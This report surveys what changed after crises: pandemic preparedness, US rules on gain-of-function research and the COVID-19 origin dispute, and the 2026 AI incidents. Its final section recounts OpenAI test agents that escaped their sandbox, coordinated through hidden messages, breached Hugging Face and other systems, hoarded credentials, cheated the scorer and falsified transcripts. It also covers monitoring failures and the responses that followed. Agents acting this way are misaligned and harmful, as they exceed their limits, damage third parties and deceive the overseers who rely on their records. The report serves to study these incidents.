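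A second report, in November 2025, covered decisions during the pandemic and estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. *Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons* (Posta, 2026) summarises how crisis management practitioners reacted to the findings. They were struck that none of the 56 members of the government's scientific advisory group had professional experience of managing a crisis.

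Posta also describes Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic that predicted overwhelmed hospitals and revealed that protective equipment was out of date. The government did not publish the report or act on it urgently enough, and officials relabelled some expired equipment as usable. A simulation is one of the cheapest warnings a government can get, but this one had little effect. Hallett therefore wanted governments to publish the results of each exercise. The independent body also matters because, without it, the government that runs an exercise decides whether it has learned enough from it.

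### Africa CDC

The African Union launched the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2022 African leaders turned it from a technical arm of the Union's administration into an autonomous agency, with more freedom to hire staff and raise money. They also gave its director general the power to declare an emergency for the whole continent.

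Jean Kaseya, the director general of Africa CDC, first used the agency's power to declare a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, for mpox, one day before WHO declared an international one. The declaration showed that African officials no longer had to wait for WHO, but the first large vaccine deliveries still came from donors and arrived very late.

The agency's main weakness is funding. By its own estimate, health aid to Africa fell by about 70% between 2021 and 2025, partly because COVID-19 programmes ended and partly because the United States and European governments cut aid. When Ebola broke out again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, experts told The Straits Times that the US withdrawal from WHO and the disruption at the CDC and the US aid agency had probably hindered the response. The White House pointed to the money and supplies it had sent. By the summer, NOTUS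 described the outbreak as on track to become the largest Ebola outbreak on record.

### What do preparedness scores measure?

These cases may be unrepresentative, so it would help to have a score for every country from before and after COVID-19. Three exist.

| Score | Who gives it | How it works | Before and after COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment under the International Health Regulations | Each government, every year | Since 2021, 35 indicators in 15 areas. The government picks one of five levels for each, and WHO converts the levels into percentages | World average of about 65% both before and after |
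| Joint External Evaluation | Visiting experts, at the government's invitation | 19 areas, such as laboratories and surveillance, with each indicator scored from 1 to 5 | Hard to compare, because WHO revised the indicators in 2022 |
| Global Health Security Index | Two American institutes and a research company | Researchers answer questions about 195 countries from public documents: 140 questions in 2019 and 171 in 2021 | World average of 38.9 out of 100 in 2021, essentially the same as in 2019 |

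The scores suggest that the worst pandemic in a century hardly changed average preparedness, but each has an obvious flaw. Governments that score themselves may be generous, or may score themselves low to attract aid. External evaluators avoid that problem, but they come only when invited, and years can pass between visits. The Index covers nearly all countries but rewards them for publishing plans. Its second edition came out in December 2021, too early to reflect most of the reforms described here.

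More seriously, high scores did not correlate with success against COVID-19. The United States ranked first in the Index in 2019, and Britain second. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that countries' scores on the Index and the external evaluations correlated with neither how quickly they detected COVID-19 nor how many people died. A much larger analysis of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, also found that the standard measures of preparedness explained little of the difference in infections and deaths.

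Poor statistics account for some of this. Rich countries have higher scores, but they also have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19, and they count deaths more completely. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and under-reporting, and found that countries with higher Index scores had suffered less than would be expected. Some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped create the Index, so they had a stake in the answer. The adjustments were sensible, but they do not settle the matter, because Brown and colleagues, who also adjusted for age, had found the opposite.

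In the *Lancet* analysis, countries where people trusted their government, and especially each other, had fewer infections. The scores largely miss this trust. The researchers estimated that, if the link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. It may not be causal, since high-trust countries differ from others in many ways. But a causal link would explain how a country can have excellent laboratories and still do badly. The scores measure what a government has built, which is close to the second and third tests of lasting change, but provide little information about the fourth.

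### What governments cut and what they let lapse

Preparedness can shrink because somebody decides to cut it or because nobody decides to continue it. The American cases include both.

| What was lost | How | Cut or lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA's mRNA projects and Moderna's bird flu contract | HHS ended them in 2025 | Cut |
| Research centres for antiviral drugs, to which the government had committed $577 million | The Trump administration ended their funding in 2025 | Cut |
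| A network that studied animal viruses able to infect people | The Trump administration ended its funding in 2025 | Cut |
| OPPR's staff | Officials left and the White House appointed nobody for a year | Both |
| About $11.4 billion in COVID-era health grants, mostly to states | HHS cancelled them in March 2025, and some states won court orders against it | A cut to money that would have lapsed later |
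| Parts of the main American law on preparedness for health emergencies | They expired in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed them two years later | Lapse |
| Hospitals' duty to report COVID-19 and flu admissions | It expired in spring 2024, and regulators restored it that November | Lapse, since repaired |

Most of the losses before 2025 were lapses, and most of the later ones were cuts. The two need different remedies. A permanent budget protects a programme from lapsing, but a new government can still cancel it, as BARDA's mRNA projects show. Opponents can at least contest a cut by questioning the officials responsible in a hearing or taking them to court, whereas a lapse rarely makes the news.

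### Why support faded

Emergency funding is temporary, and health departments used it to hire people on short-term contracts, who left when the grants ran out. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics. Congress did not provide it, although COVID-19 was still killing hundreds of Americans a day for much of that year. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and an available solution, but the politics were no longer favourable.

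Loss of trust was one reason. The Straits Times reports that in surveys by the research organisation KFF, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for information fell from 85% in March 2020 to 67% six months later, 63% in 2023 and 47% in January 2026. Nearly half of that fall came in the first six months, under the first Trump administration and long before Kennedy took office. Officials changed their advice as they learned more, often without explaining that they were still learning, and many people thought the restrictions were excessive.

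Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, acknowledged in NPR's *Public health expert reacts to latest measles milestone* (2026) that health experts had expressed certainty they did not have. He also called the pandemic "a boon for the entire anti-vaccine movement", which used the COVID-19 vaccines to attack vaccines in general. Measles has since become endemic in the United States again, which suggests that COVID-19 left the country less protected against it.

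Even a successful response can provoke a backlash. New Zealand had fewer deaths per person than comparable countries, yet a later government set up a second inquiry, which focused on vaccine mandates, lockdowns and testing. According to David Murdoch, a professor at the University of Otago, the inquiry's March 2026 report recommends a pandemic law that defines the government's powers and their limits in advance. Such a law could slow the next response, but it could also make people more willing to accept it.

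In the United States, distrust became partisan. The Trump administration contrasts its policy with what a spokesperson called the "damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". But Republicans have also differed among themselves. The first Trump administration paid for the rapid development of mRNA vaccines and started the network on animal viruses, and the second cut both. In July 2026, Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, backed a nominee to lead federal emergency preparedness only after HHS assured him that the nominee would not have the final word on mRNA, as CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reports. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, so some of these decisions may not last either.

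Another, more principled argument for spending less on preparedness is that people are ill now. In early 2026 the leaders of the National Institutes of Health wrote that its infectious-disease institute would focus on the diseases Americans currently face. HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop 'Biodefense' and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) reports that staff there were told to remove the words "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supports research on emerging diseases and related threats. Moving that money to current diseases would help some identifiable patients today, but nobody can identify the people it might otherwise save in a future pandemic.

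Competition from defence spending is a better explanation for the cuts in Europe. In February 2024 EU leaders took €1 billion from the EU's health programme, which helps fund HERA, in a budget deal that financed aid to Ukraine and added €1.5 billion for defence research and equipment. A year later Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to spend more on its armed forces. It then closed the Fleming Fund, which had equipped laboratories in Africa and Asia to track drug-resistant infections. In the United States, by contrast, the savings on vaccine research were tiny compared with the defence budget, and Kennedy justified the cuts by citing his view of the science.

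### The case that the gains will last

Many scientists would object that offices and budgets are the wrong measures of preparedness. The knowledge of how to make an mRNA vaccine, the sequencing machines and the people trained to use them all remain after a contract ends. South African and Botswanan scientists identified the omicron variant within weeks of its appearance in 2021, using equipment and skills that still exist.

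Events in 2026 strengthened the argument about vaccines. On 5 August, exactly a year after HHS announced its cuts, the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu. Later that month, Moderna and Merck announced good results from a large trial of an mRNA cancer vaccine. They had made a separate product for each recipient, which suggests how flexible the manufacturing has become.

He is probably right about the technology but less clearly right about preparedness, because flu and cancer vaccines have paying customers every year and a vaccine against a virus that has not yet spread among people has none. Congress created BARDA to fill that gap. A company with a healthy mRNA business can respond faster to a new virus than one without, but somebody still has to pay in advance for trials, spare factories and stocks.

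Laboratories also need regular spending. Sequencing machines require chemicals, maintenance and trained staff, and in poorer countries foreign donors paid for much of this. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board raised the same concern in 2025, warning that inequality, mistrust and underinvestment left the world highly vulnerable despite its scientific advances, according to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*. Vaccine designs and genetic data will last longer than Ontario's masks did, but a laboratory can lose its staff within a year if its budget is cut.

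## Have laboratory accidents and the dispute over COVID-19's origin changed the rules for risky pathogen research?

The United States has tightened its rules on gain-of-function research several times since 2014, first after laboratory accidents and then after COVID-19. Gain-of-function research means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Supporters hope it will help them anticipate dangerous viruses and design vaccines. Of all the pandemic cases, this one is closest to technology governance, because the danger would come from the research itself. A government that took the danger seriously enough could stop the research, whereas it cannot stop bats or mosquitoes from carrying viruses.

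### Accidents before 2014

In late 1977 the Soviet Union reported an influenza outbreak that had begun in China that spring. The virus was an H1N1 strain, which had disappeared from people twenty years earlier, and it mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before. It was nearly identical to samples from around 1950. An influenza virus that had been circulating since then would have changed a great deal, so someone had probably kept this one frozen.

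WHO asked laboratories in the Soviet Union and China whether they had been working with the virus. They said they had not, and in 1978 WHO ruled out a laboratory origin. Most virologists now think that people reintroduced the strain, but they disagree about how. In 2015 Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued that a trial of a live vaccine was a more likely source than an escape from a research laboratory. The episode is the best candidate for a pandemic caused by science, but no government is known to have changed its rules because of it.

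Laboratory infections with SARS provided a clearer warning. Between September 2003 and April 2004, after the epidemic had ended, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus at work. In Beijing it spread outside the laboratory and killed a researcher's mother. Investigators traced the infections to the laboratories within weeks. Governments acted quickly when the cause was clear and the laboratory was their own. China issued national safety rules for pathogen laboratories in November 2004, and Singapore passed a law on dangerous biological agents in 2005.

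### The American incidents of 2014

Three safety failures at US federal laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. A CDC laboratory had passed on anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead, which may have exposed dozens of staff. A scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox, some still viable, in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The CDC also admitted that one of its influenza laboratories had accidentally sent out samples contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. Nobody fell ill, so all three were near misses.

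That October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and cited the incidents as a reason. But none of the incidents had involved a gain-of-function experiment. They were failures of ordinary laboratory care, and the obvious remedies are better training, inventories and checks.

Kingdon's model explains the mismatch fairly well. Scientists had been arguing about gain-of-function research since 2011, when two teams reported making H5N1 easier to transmit between mammals. In July 2014 a group of critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for limits on such work. They had a solution ready when the accidents drew attention to a related problem. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten.

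### Five rules in twelve years

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | New federal money for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS | Funding agencies, which could grant exceptions | Not covered, but the White House asked for a voluntary pause |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Health department grants likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" | A departmental committee advises and the funding agency decides | Not covered |
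| Policy of May 2024 | Federally funded research that others could misuse, and research that enhances pathogens with pandemic potential | Researchers and their institutions assess the work, and the government decides whether to fund it | Not covered |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Suspends federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and ends it in China and other countries with weak oversight | Agency heads, who report exceptions to the White House | Orders a strategy for it within 180 days |
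| Policy of July 2026 | Prohibits federal funding of such research and requires a review of borderline projects | A single federal body advises and the funding agency decides | Institutions with federal life-sciences money must report it; others need not |

The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Its weakness was that the departmental committee saw only the projects that a funding agency chose to send, and by early 2021 it had reviewed three. NIH never sent it the grant that had supported research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, because officials judged that the work did not meet the framework's definition of research that needed review.

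The 2024 policy was partly a response to that grant. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the new rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan in which researchers had manipulated bat viruses only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than an earlier draft would have covered.

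The policy never took effect. Universities had a year to prepare for its start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and, according to a University of Maine summary, announced that it would end or suspend support for existing projects.

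### What the 2026 policy prohibits

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. First, the research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to evade vaccines or recreating an extinct one. Second, the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals.

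A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to the same outcomes and consequences. The government may fund this after a review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and draws up a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category.
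3. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

How strict the policy is depends on what counts as a substantial risk, because it disqualifies projects with a substantial risk of a bad outcome but not those where one is merely possible. A project counts as having "potential" only if experts consider the outcome more than a remote possibility, but the policy doesn't specify how large a risk is substantial. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls in 2014 and still does, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had studied the 1977 outbreak, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

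Researchers still make the first judgement about their own work, as they did under the 2024 policy, but mistakes can now bring heavy penalties. If a project unexpectedly meets the prohibited definition, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report it, both the researcher and the institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. These penalties should discourage careless declarations, but they may also persuade cautious universities to avoid the whole field. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping some of the research the policy describes would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

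In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That is fair, since the 2014 pause was always meant to be temporary. But the prohibition and the review process were not fully working when the policy appeared. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the agencies published guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, and it is unclear whether the government met either deadline. A long enough delay would in effect ban work that the policy is supposed to allow.

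The accidents of 2014 are more relevant to a different reform, a draft safety policy that NIH published in August 2026. The policy would extend NIH's rules for genetic-engineering laboratories to all biohazards and drop some requirements for low-risk work. This kind of rule is meant to address problems such as a mislabelled vial in a freezer, whether or not anyone has enhanced the pathogen inside. The public had until 19 October to respond, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

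### The gap around private money

Most American rules on risky pathogen research apply only to people who receive federal money, although privately funded research can be just as dangerous. The Congressional Research Service found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception is the Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work.

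The 2025 order tried to close this gap by telling officials to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to draft any legislation they needed, both within 180 days. More than fourteen months later, the U.S. Government policy still left the subject to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would require Congress to act. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the position in the same terms on 17 November.

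Under the 2026 policy, a university or company that receives any federal life-sciences money must check all of its research against the definitions and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year, even if someone else funds them. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, though failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal money later. Purely computational work on designing pathogens remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

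### Where the question of COVID-19's origin stands

Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. The two main explanations are that people caught the virus from an animal, probably through the wildlife trade, and that someone caught it during research. Many of the earliest known patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live animals, which favours the first explanation. But no one has found an infected animal from that period, and Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses, whose full records China has not shared.

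WHO's scientific advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence, on balance, suggested an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

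American intelligence agencies are also divided. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart quotes a January 2025 intelligence memo that the government released after a lawsuit. Hart favours the laboratory explanation, but the quoted passages give it only limited support.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
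| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021; the released text does not make their current levels clear |

In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is thin, fragmentary or doubtful. The CIA therefore favored one of two explanations on little evidence. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80–95% in 2020, but the service has not published its evidence.

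In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, released more documents and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the infectious-disease institute at NIH, of lying to Congress about his part in the affair. Fauci had earlier called similar accusations "preposterous". He has said that a natural origin and a laboratory origin both remain possible, but that the evidence favours a natural one. Çebi Demir (2026) notes in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies still had not reached a definitive conclusion.

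Whether the virus came from a laboratory is a separate question from whether gain-of-function research created it, though people often confuse the two. A "research-related incident" could mean that a scientist caught an unmodified virus while collecting samples in a cave. By 2023, almost all the American agencies thought nobody had genetically engineered the virus. So even proof of a laboratory accident would not show that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. It might instead strengthen the case for rules on fieldwork and ordinary laboratory safety.

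### Why doubt blocks treaties but not domestic rules

The White House's 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, treats the dispute over COVID-19's origin as settled, claiming that COVID-19 "revealed the risk" of research on pathogens without adequate safeguards. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* goes too far the other way by calling the lab-leak theory unsupported. The theory is unproven, but it has some support, since three intelligence agencies think it more likely than not.

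A government can have good reason to regulate pathogen research at home without knowing how COVID-19 began. If there is even a one in ten chance that research caused the pandemic's seven million reported deaths, it is responsible for 700,000 of them in expectation, which would justify considerable inconvenience to laboratories. The reappearance of influenza in 1977 and the SARS infections of 2003–04 also show that research can release a virus.

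An international agreement is harder to reach because it needs the consent of the government under suspicion. In 2021 China rejected a WHO plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and in 2025 it suggested that the virus might have come from the United States. China would see a treaty with inspections as an admission, but the United States would suspect a cover-up if inspections were left out. After Chernobyl, by contrast, nobody disputed where the fallout came from, so governments could discuss what to do next time without first arguing about blame.

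Blame can also make domestic action easier. The 2025 order blames the Biden administration for lax oversight and for funding research in China, so a president could use it to accuse both a domestic rival and China. But the other party may then see the rule as an accusation and repeal it when it returns to power. The order departs less from earlier policy than its rhetoric suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted that its list of worrying outcomes resembled those in earlier policies. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, placed the order in a long bipartisan tradition but warned that it threatened research needed for pandemic preparedness.

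### Other countries and treaties

No treaty specifically restricts gain-of-function research. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and does not regulate the safety of peaceful research. The Pandemic Agreement would require its parties to manage laboratory risks, but it would not ban any kind of experiment. WHO published non-binding guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022, and its members passed a non-binding resolution on laboratory safety in 2024.

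The American policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, but it gives other countries little reason to follow beyond access to American research money, which hardly matters to foreign laboratories that don't depend on it.

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021 and requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. Legislators had begun work on it before the pandemic, so COVID-19 probably accelerated the law but did not inspire it. Britain and Canada regulate work with dangerous pathogens through general safety and licensing laws that also apply to private laboratories, so they had a smaller gap to close than the United States, and neither has copied the American ban.

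### Did governments do nothing after COVID-19?

Until the end of 2022, governments did almost nothing new about gain-of-function research, even after a pandemic that it might have caused. In the United States, the 2017 framework was still in force, and the main change had been to add certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the Select Agent list in 2021. Some people claim that governments did nothing at all after the pandemic, and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has used the case as an argument about AI.

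The rules have changed since late 2022. That December, Congress barred the health department from funding certain pathogen research in countries of concern, in the same law that created the White House pandemic office. In 2023, the department cut off the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years, and Florida banned research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, including privately funded research. The 2024 and 2026 policies and the 2025 order followed.

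COVID-19 was not the only cause. In January 2020, before they knew that a pandemic was coming, US officials asked their biosecurity advisers to reconsider parts of the 2017 framework. But that review was modest and largely about transparency, and it probably would not have led to a prohibition without the suspicion of a laboratory leak in Wuhan.

Governments have not acted together, and the United States has neither passed a general law on risky pathogen research nor stopped private laboratories from doing the research it will no longer fund. The US government dropped its 2024 policy a day before it was due to start, and a future president could withdraw the 2026 policy just as easily. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a review board for federally funded research by law. That would make the board harder to abolish, but privately funded research would still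 not be covered.

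## What have the AI incidents of 2026 changed so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. By early December, AI companies had paused some of their work, six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and members of Congress had proposed several bills, none of which had become law. The breach cannot have caused all of these measures, because some were under way before it happened.

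### The breach of Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model that works on a task on its own, using tools such as a computer. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skill. Each one had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, without access to the internet or contact with agents on other tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and many of those stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

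AI agents found a way to leave messages for each other and a way to reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

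The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. Most of them already had the hidden code, but they had got it by cheating and expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so the attack gained them nothing.

The breach is best described as a near miss with some damage, because the harm was trivial compared with Chernobyl or Ebola. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application hosted on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

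| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and the security team starts to repair it |
| 8 July | The message board reappears after OpenAI restarts its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
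| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent but does not know whose |
| 19 July | An alarm goes off at OpenAI, which starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts, but it took OpenAI's records to establish whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then disclosed its role within about a day. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. If the company had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who was responsible.

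Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. One team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the people who handled the crash in July did not know how significant it was. They fixed the damaged service and restarted the tests. Soviet nuclear officials made a worse version of this mistake before Chernobyl.

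The outside investigation by Wijk and his colleagues looked mostly at 7–13 July, and did not examine the earlier training incidents or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the scorer rather than the investigators. Still, this is a new difficulty for accident investigators, because AI agents, unlike reactors, can falsify the records of what they did.

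Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of its agents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The breach of Hugging Face was the largest of several similar failures, which makes it harder to dismiss as one company's bad luck.

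### Loss of control or a badly guarded test?

People disagreed about what the breach showed. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Nate Soares took it as a warning about loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and the journalist Eoin Higgins saw it as a foreseeable failure of restrictions and considered the phrase "rogue AI" an exaggeration.

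Much of OpenAI's evidence supports the second reading. The company told its models to hack, gave many of them tasks that may have been impossible, and switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. When it later ran the same kind of test with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

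Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

The August reports make it hard to believe the same article's suggestion that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued because of its goal. Another decided that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, which shows that the models could recognise the boundary. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

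Words such as "decided" and "refused" describe the text these agents produced and the actions that followed, without implying that the agents felt anything. For an incident to count as a warning, it is enough that a system takes harmful actions nobody asked for, even though its own reasoning identifies them as out of bounds. Malice isn't required. Some of the agents collected access and passwords because these might be useful to the group later. Under Carlsmith's definition, which requires misaligned power-seeking, the breach qualifies as a warning shot far more clearly than Bing's chatbot did.

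Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what "cannot promptly stop it" means. The company began stopping the tests on the day its alarm went off, and there is no sign that the agents could have prevented this. By then, eight days had passed since they entered Hugging Face, and the attack had already subsided, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended on their own. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice what its systems are doing, but weaker evidence that a developer could not stop them once it knew.

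Both readings fit what happened in July, but they imply different remedies. If the restrictions were the main problem, companies can carry on with better isolation and monitoring. If the main problem was the models' behaviour, restrictions will only delay further incidents, because more capable models will find more ways around them. OpenAI partly accepts both readings, since it is strengthening its isolation and also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", and added that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. That prediction is probably right, but the company responsible for the incident also has an interest in emphasising it.

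### Pauses by the companies

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said it tightened its safeguards because of both the breach and the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release, so it might have slowed down somewhat even without the breach. The new safety rules are more clearly linked to the July breach. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in training and tests where they use tools. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

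Anthropic announced similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connects it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

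The companies lost time to their competitors by making these pauses, so the pauses were more than public relations. But each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside it could enforce either decision. AI companies have not yet created anything like INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body.

### An accord without enforcement

The White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is the closest the United States has come to a common standard since the breach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has described the approach as "self-policing".

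The accord's wording suggests that the incidents influenced it, because one of the promises closely resembles what happened in July. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

On 4 October Trump announced a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. (An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.) The task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

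- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models;
- by 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance;
- around 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, the task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

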